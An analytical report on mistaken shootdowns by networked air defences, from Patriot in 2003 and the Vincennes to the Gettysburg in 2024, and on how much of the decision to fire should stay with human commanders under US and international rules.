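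A much simpler connection might have been enough. The British board thought the lack of voice and data links may have made it harder for the battery to get the Mode 1 codes. Those codes could have helped if the fault in the Tornado disabled only the encrypted mode, but not if the power failure shut down the whole transponder, because the aircraft would then have been unable to answer in Mode 1 either.

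Whether a larger network would have prevented the Hornet shootdown depends on which sensors it added. More Patriot radars could have produced more mistaken reports. Tracks from a different type of sensor, such as an AWACS aircraft, would have been more useful, because they could have shown two friendly jets in the area and no missile. But the command post had only seconds, and the soldiers would have had to doubt their own radars because another display showed no missile, even though two batteries had already agreed that there was one. Better tracks also would not have corrected the misunderstanding about ready status.

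Even a modern network such as IBCS can send a wrong label for an aircraft to every control post at once. The two losses therefore support connecting batteries to independent sources of identification, but only weakly support connecting them to each other.

### The Navy's use of similar automation

Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared Patriot with Aegis, the air defence system on many U.S. Navy ships. Aegis has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but the Army and Navy chose to use them differently.

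Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The crew can also separately switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks. The Navy warned sailors in its training material that their equipment might be wrong, whereas Patriot crews learned to trust theirs.

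This supports Hawley's view that the Army had a choice about how to use its automation, but it does not show that the Navy's choice is safer. A ship has a bigger crew than a battery, a different mission and different traffic around it, and there have been too few accidents to compare rates. The *Vincennes*, which shot down the Iranian airliner, was an Aegis cruiser. Another Aegis cruiser shot down a Navy jet in December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison (Marine Corps Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

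The Navy's 1991 training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, acknowledges that IFF equipment may be faulty and recommends sending aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sceptical crew following that rule would have reached the same conclusion about the Tornado as the Patriot crew did.

Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. This could describe the Tornado incident, since the British board says the crew launched the missile. But it doesn't seem to fit Hawley's account of the Hornet incident, in which the batteries were in automatic mode and nobody meant to fire.

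### What changed afterwards

The quickest change was an Air Force order, issued after a Patriot battery shot down the Hornet, that barred batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came that needed intercepting, so the restriction did the coalition no harm. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

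The Army then worked on communication links and software. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio to connect battalion command posts with the higher headquarters that identify aircraft and authorise fire. It also lists software that better identifies, classifies and matches tracks. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

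The Army also tried a larger command team, because it had concluded that two people in a van were no longer enough to run an engagement. It added a fire coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion's command post. If the idea worked, the decision to fire would move from the battery to the centre.

Hawley's team helped evaluate the new software and the new centre in a 2006 test. The team found that simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", as were conditions that lead to it, including lost or wrongly matched tracks and broken network connections. But the crews had not reached their training goals before the test began, so it could not show how well the software would have worked with better-trained crews. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided.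 According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

By 2017 Hawley saw some improvement. The Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, had added further checks before firing, and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications and to practise on cases like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as scripted. Hawley does not count them, so it is unclear whether they had become rarer.

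## What do other mistaken shootdowns show about networked air defence?

Poor communication links were only part of Patriot's problem in 2003, and better links do not always prevent mistaken shootdowns. Two American warships have shot down aircraft, one civilian and one friendly, while their networks held evidence that could have prevented the mistakes. An Iranian battery that had lost contact with its command, according to Iran, shot down an airliner. In 2026 friendly fire brought down three American fighters over Kuwait, and nobody has publicly given a full explanation.

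### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and was climbing along its normal route to Dubai. The cruiser's crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship and fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff.

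Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's statements with recordings from the ship's Aegis system. According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily and was at about 12,000 feet when the captain fired, but the crew had reported it at 7,800 feet and descending. The computer had the correct height, although the naval analyst Steven Wills, discussing the case with American Homefront Project (2025), concluded that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive".

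The large screens showed a track's position and course but not its height, which an operator had to look up on a small screen of numbers. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to remember the last figure and compare it with the new one. Fogarty recommended adding height to the large screens.

The crew had decided earlier that the aircraft was an F-14. A sailor reported a military IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s, although the recordings contain only a civilian code from the airliner. He had probably left the IFF equipment aimed at the place where he first queried the aircraft. For about 90 seconds it kept receiving replies from around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The report of an F-14 spread over the ship's voice circuits, and the crew interpreted later information to fit it.

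Later analysts have suggested that a changed track number contributed to the mistake about height. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had numbered it 4131. The data link matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131, as designed. That freed 4474, which by these accounts went to an American aircraft descending far away. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who typed in the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's height.

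This explanation is plausible, but Fogarty's investigation put more weight on stress and expectation. Looking up the wrong track once would explain one false report, but the crew reported a falling altitude several times, so somebody would have had to keep using the old number.

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread or overlooked evidence rather than overruling a machine's identification. They had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because it came from Bandar Abbas, and the label stayed. Aegis had the correct height and a civilian IFF code, but military aircraft can send a civilian code too. Some authors, including Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, cite the crew as having rejected correct advice, and a few write incorrectly that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian.

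Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain of the *Vincennes* might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. That is a good defence of the radar but not of the displays. The network also worked, apart from the possible confusion over the track number. The *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain did not consider it a threat.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

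On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack. The Guards used a Tor, a short-range system with its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021. They wrote that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it properly, which left its bearings about 105 degrees out. The airliner was approaching from the direction of the airport, to the south-east, but appeared on the display to be coming from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. About 20 seconds later he fired without permission, although his orders forbade firing if he could not reach the centre. He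 fired again half a minute after that.

If this account is true, then of the four cases, this one most strongly supports integration. Another radar would have shown the aircraft in a different place. At a range of 15 km, a 105-degree error moves a target by about 24 km, so the registration software described earlier could have detected the fault from the tracks of a single airliner.

Sharing tracks without that software might not have been enough. The crew would have seen an airliner on its normal route and, 24 km away, an unknown aircraft coming towards them. Both tracks were the same aircraft, and the battery guides its missile with its own radar, so firing at the unknown aircraft would still have hit the airliner. The network would also have needed a working link, which Iran says failed. Closing the airspace for the night would have protected the airliner without any new equipment.

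Canada lost many citizens and residents on the flight, and its government appointed its own team to examine the evidence. In June 2021 the team called Iran's account "disingenuous, misleading and superficial". It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but it blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for leaving the airspace open and for how they had prepared and supervised the battery. Canada's Transportation Safety Board complained that the Iranian report described what had happened without explaining why. An Ontario court had gone further in May 2021 and ruled that the missile launches were intentional, in a civil case that Iran did not defend.

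The geometry supports one part of the criticism, because an error in bearing rotates the picture around the radar but leaves range, height and speed unchanged. The crew could still have seen an aircraft climbing at an airliner's normal speed a few minutes after a scheduled departure. Misalignment explains why the aircraft appeared in an unexpected place, but not why the operator was so sure it was a threat.

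The evidence for the misalignment and the lost message also comes mainly from Iran, whose forces fired. Iran had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed one vehicle and its crew, so the case supports integration only to the extent that this explanation is credible.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi forces had been attacking the carrier's group, which had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The cruiser's crew thought the jets were more cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two aviators ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. The cruiser's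 crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

In a 152-page investigation released in December 2025, the Navy traced the mistake back to the months before the attack. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A ten-day joint exercise had been cut to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). The cruiser was not involved in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

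The ship's equipment had been failing for weeks. According to Business Insider, the Navy had found "significant degradation" early in the deployment in the system that lets the cruiser work with other units, with problems in identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several kinds of IFF fault that sailors described to the investigators. The display could show outdated replies or no Mode 5 replies, fail to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, or draw tracks that spiralled. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), a secondary account, gives an average of 11 identification failures a day. If that is right, the crew dealt with one about every two hours and may have come to see them as routine.

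According to the timeline in Marine Corps Times, Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the shots. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, and commanders kept some of the strike aircraft in the air to defend the ships. This change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors about it.

Several problems coincided as the jets came back. The watch changed in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the fighting. A helicopter was landing, so the ship had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know about the IFF fault, and sailors believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the displays as unknown.

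### What a missing label means

It mattered that the crew did not know about the fault, because an unlabelled track is more likely to be friendly when the network is working badly. Suppose 40 friendly aircraft and two enemy missiles are in the air. If the network correctly labels 99% of the friendly aircraft, an average of 0.4 of them will appear as unknown, along with the two missiles, so about 83% of the unknown tracks are hostile. If a fault reduces the share of labelled aircraft to 70%, 12 friendly aircraft appear as unknown, and only about 14% of the unknown tracks are hostile.

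These figures are only illustrative, but an unknown track would look the same on the display in both cases. A crew that believes the network is working properly will treat the track as a probable missile. The Navy's investigators described this kind of mistake as an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes a further weakness. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his details are claims. He says that the ship automatically sends an IFF query before firing, and that its missile system will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. That safeguard would work only when the reply gets through, and Eyer says a software fault sometimes trapped Mode 5 replies inside Aegis, along with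 the Link 16 messages in which friendly aircraft report their positions.

Eyer also says one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked up the jet again, somebody identified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the same software. He could have reported it aloud, which Eyer thinks might have prevented the shot. A digital report saves time and keeps the voice circuits clear, but the sender may not notice that nobody has received it.

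### Did the network or the crew fail?

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only human causes. It lists a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means sailors speak up, and persist, when they think somebody is making a mistake. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the faults it describes.

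The full investigation's conclusion lists the faulty IFF and a problem with the position reports on Link 16 among the causes. Officials told TWZ that the IFF fault affected the whole fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

The equipment only partly explains the shots. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators found people across the group had enough information and time to prevent them. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, many presumably with the same software fault, and no other is known to have shot down a friendly jet. That suggests it happened on this ship because of the separation from the group, the missed planning and the change of watch. There may have been near misses elsewhere that were not made public. In February 2024 a German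 warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and Business Insider reports that the missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The group was also slow to correct the mistake. A military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that the cruiser had been treating as a missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the admiral, gave no order to stop.

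The investigators thought the admiral should have prevented the second shot. This is a demanding standard, because the two shots were only about a minute apart. The rest of the five minutes made no difference to the second jet, but the third could have been lost in that time if the cruiser had fired again.

Published accounts do not describe any software recommending the shots. The captain made the decision, and the investigators judged it wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The evidence therefore points to connected failures of the network and the people. The network's faults did much more harm because nobody told the new watch about them.

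### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, friendly fire destroyed three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Iran was then attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. U.S. Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defences had hit the fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) takes its count of lost aircraft from Congressional Research Service figures.

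Later reports attribute the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter, although "air defences" suggests a missile battery. According to Valduga, analysts who examined footage concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the F-15Es. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, citing sources, also calls the incident Kuwaiti friendly fire.

If a fighter pilot fired, investigators would need to know what he could see, what a controller told him and whether the two air forces were sharing tracks. The link could have failed, leaving him without the F-15Es' identity, or it could have given him a wrong one. He could also have had the correct identity and overlooked it. As of October 2026, no published findings establish which of these happened, so the case is not evidence for or against automation.

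### One error on every display

A network can spread an error as efficiently as a correct track. On Link 16, the identity the reporting unit enters appears on every other unit's display. Other units can dispute it, but only if someone notices that it is wrong. With separate systems, three control posts might have given the aircraft three different identities, and the disagreement would have warned them.

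Agreement between displays is therefore easy to mistake for confirmation. Suppose one track in 100 is hostile, and a system always flags the hostile one but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The value of a second flag depends on where it comes from:

| Evidence | Chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|
| One flag | 17% |
| A second flag from an independent system | 80% |
| A second flag from a system that shares half of the first one's false alarms | 28% |
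| A copy of the first flag on another display | 17% |

An officer who mistakes the copy for an independent report will be about 80% sure of something that is probably false. The situation in the third row may be the most common in practice, because an unusual flight path or a source of interference can cause the same error in two radars of the same type, as may have happened with the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

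Merging tracks can also hide disagreement between sensors. Good software gives the crew the single symbol they want for each aircraft, but that symbol has only one label, even if one radar's data suggest an airliner and another's suggest a missile. By Iran's account of flight 752, such a conflict would have been the best warning available.

Voice circuits also spread errors. On the *Vincennes*, the false report of an F-14 passed by word of mouth from one console to the rest of the room. But a listener can recognise the speaker and ask how he knows, whereas a symbol usually carries less information about its source.

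### Tracks that are out of date

When reports on an aircraft stop arriving, the software usually keeps the track for a while and moves it along the last known course. This is sensible because radars often miss targets and messages often get lost. But the symbol then shows a predicted position. If a jet flying at 200 m/s turns through a right angle as the link fails, it will be about 8.5 km from its symbol after 30 seconds.

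The radar may then detect the jet in its real position, too far from the old track for the software to match the two. The crew sees a friendly aircraft where there is nothing and an unknown aircraft that has suddenly appeared. The software may also attach the friendly track to an enemy aircraft that flies close to the predicted position, and so label the enemy as friendly.

Engineers can make the software delete old tracks sooner, but then friendly aircraft will vanish from the display whenever the link is interrupted for a few seconds, and reappear as unknown. No setting prevents both outdated tracks and these disappearances. The outdated IFF replies on the *Gettysburg* were a similar fault, because old information looked new.

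### Jamming and intrusion

Batteries that share a radio network can lose their data at the same moment if an enemy jams it, which seldom happens to batteries operating separately. Military links such as Link 16 change frequency many times a second to make jamming difficult, and a network with several routes can survive the loss of one, as IBCS did in its 2020 test. A strong jammer close to the fighting may still cut off several units at once, probably during an attack, when they most need each other's radars.

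Satellite navigation is a less obvious shared weakness. Many units use it to fix their positions and set their clocks. If false signals shifted all their readings in the same way, registration could not detect the error.

Intrusion could be worse than jamming because the crew may not notice it. An intruder could add tracks, delete them or change their identities, and each display would look normal. Press reports have claimed that Israel interfered with Syria's air defence network in this way before bombing a suspected reactor in 2007, but neither government has confirmed the interference.

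The evidence is better for attacks that disable a shared service. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, whose users included the Ukrainian armed forces. Western governments blamed Russia. The modems were in many places, but they accepted commands from the same management system, so one intrusion could reach them all.

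### When a central node fails

Central control proved a weakness for Iraq's air defences in January 1991. The country's air defence network, Kari, connected radars and missile batteries through a national centre in Baghdad and a few sector centres. American-led forces attacked these centres at the start of the Gulf War. Many batteries still had their missiles and radars, but they had to fight without warning or direction from the centres. Those that kept their own radars on for longer became easier targets for anti-radiation missiles.

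Sharing radars through a centre can reduce the time each battery spends without tracks, but it also means that one failure can leave every battery without them. If ten separate batteries each have a radar that is out of action 10% of the time, each lacks tracks 10% of the time, but there is practically no chance that ordinary faults will leave all ten without them at once. If the batteries instead share all their radars through a centre that is out of action 1% of the time, each lacks tracks only 1% of the time, but all ten lose them together.

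An enemy makes this worse because he can choose when to attack the centre. A second centre helps if it can take over quickly. If each centre is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down 0.01% of the time. But two centres with the same software do not fail independently, because the same fault or intrusion can stop both.

A central node can also be a unit with authority over others. The *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the whole group, so its mistaken picture led to missile launches even though people elsewhere in the group could see that the jets were friendly. Giving the task to another ship that night might have helped, but the commanders would have needed to know how unreliable the *Gettysburg*'s identification equipment had become. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the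 group.

A battery that can go back to its own radar is no worse equipped than before integration, though its crew may be out of practice. But a battery can't do this if the force has moved its radar elsewhere because the network made it seem unnecessary.

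## How much of the decision to fire should stay with the commander?

In several of the mistaken shootdowns, the crew had less than a minute to decide. Even when a commander has the right to decide, the time available limits how much of the decision people can really keep.

### How much time is there?

Suppose a cruise missile is flying at 250 m/s straight towards a base, and the battery beside the base must hit it at least 5 km out. The interceptor averages 900 m/s, and the software needs 15 seconds to form a track. The time left for the decision is

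t = (D − d)/v − d/u − s

Here D is the distance at which a radar first detects the missile, d is the 5 km limit, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's speed and s is the time needed to form a track. If hills hide the missile until it is 15 km away, it reaches the limit 40 seconds after detection. Forming the track takes 15 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight about 5.6, which leaves the crew about 19 seconds to decide. If a distant radar on the network detects the missile at 60 km, they have about 199 seconds.

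In three minutes a crew can repeat the IFF query, call the regional commander and see whether the object turns. The battery can fire using its own radar, which will detect the missile at 15 km, about 34 seconds before the last moment to launch. The distant radar therefore only has to provide an early warning on the shared air picture, as long as the crew matches it to the right track.

The extra time also makes a second shot possible. If the crew needs 10 seconds to check whether the first interceptor hit, it must decide about 20 seconds sooner. That leaves 180 seconds to decide with the distant radar, but none with the near one.

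In a mass attack, the commander has to divide the available time among the targets. The last column of the table assumes that one officer judges one target at a time and that the battery can launch at all 20 at once.

| Target | Detected at | Time to decide | Time per target if 20 arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile, 250 m/s | 15 km | 19 s | 1 s |
| Cruise missile, 250 m/s | 60 km | 199 s | 10 s |
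| Propeller drone, 50 m/s | 15 km | 179 s | 9 s |
| Propeller drone, 50 m/s | 60 km | 1,079 s | 54 s |
| Ballistic missile, 1,500 m/s | 60 km | 16 s | 0.8 s |

If about ten cruise missiles arrive together, the officer has only 20 seconds for each, which cancels the whole benefit of the distant radar. Drones are more numerous but slower. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities in October 2025 at about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles. An officer who needs 15 seconds per target could judge about 70 propeller drones detected at 60 km before having to fire at any of them. Large numbers alone are therefore a weaker reason for automatic fire than they seem, at least when the network detects the drones early. Small drones that appear only a few kilometres away leave much less time.

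Armed forces may also use the extra time to attack more targets instead of thinking longer about each one. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the United States expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### Three ways to divide the decision

The software could fire by itself at fast or numerous targets, within limits that people set beforehand, such as the kinds of target, the area and the hours. An officer who must approve every shot, with one second per missile, can only approve without checking or let missiles through. Even with the distant radar, an officer who takes 15 seconds per approval would get to only 13 of the 20 cruise missiles in time. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that a hurried officer would approve many of the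 wrong shots the software proposes. A commander who sets the limits an hour earlier has time to find out what is flying in the area and whether it is really closed to other traffic.

CSIS wants people to move "onto the loop rather than in it", and argues against waiting because Russia is learning from every engagement. But it argues mainly from the need to win, and says little about friendly aircraft that software mistakes for targets. Limits on firing protect those aircraft only if the software applies them correctly. A rule to fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the Hornet in 2003, because the batteries had labelled it a ballistic missile.

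Others want a person to approve every shot, as in Intelic's trial. That person may have information that the software lacks. Approval also limits how far a software fault can spread. A faulty firing rule can act at every battery on the network within seconds, whereas separate officers would each have to make the same mistake. When a distant radar gives 199 seconds to respond to a single missile, asking a person barely weakens the defence.

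This rule is weak because it doesn't specify how carefully the officer must look. An officer can satisfy it with one click for twenty targets or with a three-minute check. According to NDTV, a Pentagon official told reporters that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles fits that statement only if switching the mode on counts as the decision.

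Authority can also vary with the type of target, the airspace and the confidence in the identification. The earlier condition for a worthwhile shot, h × V > (1 − h) × F, can be rearranged as

h > F / (F + V)

where h is the chance that the track is hostile, V the damage it would do and F the harm of hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft. Suppose V is 10. If the only other objects in a closed area are friendly drones, and losing one counts as 1, firing is justified once h is above 9%. If the object could be an airliner, whose loss counts as 190, h must be above 95%. One fixed rule for both cases would either let missiles through or endanger passengers.

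Patriot crews already work roughly this way, with approval for aircraft and automatic fire for ballistic missiles. The Tornado shootdown shows the danger of relying on software for both the type of target and the confidence, because a single wrong label can make a friendly aircraft a target and also remove the human approval that might have saved it. People can find out what is flying without the classifier by closing the airspace and asking air traffic control what is still in it. Varying authority seems the best of the three arrangements if automatic fire depends on that airspace check as well as on the label. It also requires crews to know which mode they are in, which the director in the Hornet shootdown apparently did not.

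### Has human control already become a formality?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that much of this decision passed to automated systems long ago. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 air defence systems and studied failures involving four of them. Their cases are the Patriot losses, the *Vincennes*, flight 752 and Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people.

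Bode and Watts think human control has become meaningless in two ways. When it is time to fire, the system is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. Over the decades, designers have also handed more tasks to the machine, leaving the operator with less to decide and a role that is small but "impossibly complex". At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and Bode and Watts think this use has made a reduced human role look normal before governments have agreed how much control to require.

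Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses such as misclassified tracks, understand the situation well enough, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. Operators should also be able to abort. Bode and Watts want international law to make the three conditions hard limits on autonomous weapons, and warn that good training is necessary but cannot guarantee control.

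The Tornado case fits Bode and Watts's argument well. The crew had not learned to recognise false alarms, was cut off from the wider air picture and had at most a minute to decide. The *Vincennes* fits less well, since the computer had the correct height and the crew misread it. By Iran's account, the operator who shot down flight 752 fired without permission. Bode and Watts could answer that these crews did not understand the situation. That is true, but the remedy may then be better information rather than less automation. They also chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their study cannot show how often human control fails. They support a new treaty and published the study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group.

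The case for automating the decision to fire is stronger when the targets are crewless missiles and drones over a closed area than when aircraft share the airspace. A mistaken shot at a stray drone usually wastes an interceptor, though debris can hurt people below. Many of the attacks on Ukraine fit this case. But the argument holds only if somebody has actually closed the area, which Iran had not done over Tehran, and if the object really is crewless. Both aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 had been classified as missiles.

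The time available also limits what the three conditions can achieve. A crew can learn the system's weaknesses in training and build its understanding of the situation during a shift. But it has to scrutinise each target during the attack, which it might manage in 199 seconds but hardly in 19.

### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the U.S. government calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and that human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not necessarily controlling it manually. A commander who switches on automatic fire for a defined area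 could therefore comply. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping ambiguities from the 2012 version.

A weapon must also complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get the operator's input. The display must clearly show which actions the system will carry out and which the operator must perform.

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three to approve it again before fielding. It exempts much air defence from this review, because it excludes operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", even if the weapon is networked and located elsewhere. These weapons still need testing and ordinary approval. The exemption covers "materiel targets", meaning equipment,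 and does not itself distinguish missiles from crewed aircraft. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a gap. CSIS would widen the definition to include command software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This makes sense for a system like IBCS, where the network may choose both the target and the launcher. But it might change little for air defence, because the exemption already covers networked defence. A narrower exemption, such as one that applied only in closed airspace, would have more effect.

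The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defense secretary how he would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning about friendly fire. Gallego added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

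A U.S. Senate committee approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the committee's rules.

The Pentagon is speeding up approvals for counter-drone weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints an announcement of a memorandum under which legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. Services are not to repeat a safety review of the same system unless a change creates a new risk. The memorandum leaves the rules for using these weapons unchanged. Reusing a review is reasonable if the new site resembles the old one, but a gun tested on an empty range poses a different risk near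 an airport.

A written policy also does not guarantee that projects will follow it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including target identification. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small sample of more than 300.

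### International rules

In November 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration, which is not legally binding, asks states to train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, to test systems for their intended uses, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

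Allies use similar but not identical terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how many seconds a battery's crew should spend on a track or what evidence they should check.

Talks on stricter rules take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. Earlier drafts called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and listed limits on targets, duration and area as ways to maintain them. Automatic fire over a closed area for a set period could meet such a rule.

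The conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

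The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A battery that fires automatically at missiles would probably be restricted but not banned, though it might count as unpredictable if it used a learned firing policy whose choices nobody could foresee.

The law of war already applies to the decision to fire. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions counts violence in defence as an attack, so these duties cover a battery defending its own base. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary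 law.

The duty of precaution includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and cancelling the attack if it turns out not to be. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A crew with 19 seconds and one radar may do enough by sending an IFF query and checking the flight path. If a network gives the same crew 199 seconds and a second radar, the law can reasonably require more checks. Governments can also take precautions before any target appears, most obviously by closing the airspace.

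The rule of distinction protects civilians, so the crew that shot down the Tornado did not break it by hitting an allied military aircraft. Rules of engagement, safety rules and military discipline have to protect friendly aircrews, and governments can change these without waiting for a treaty.

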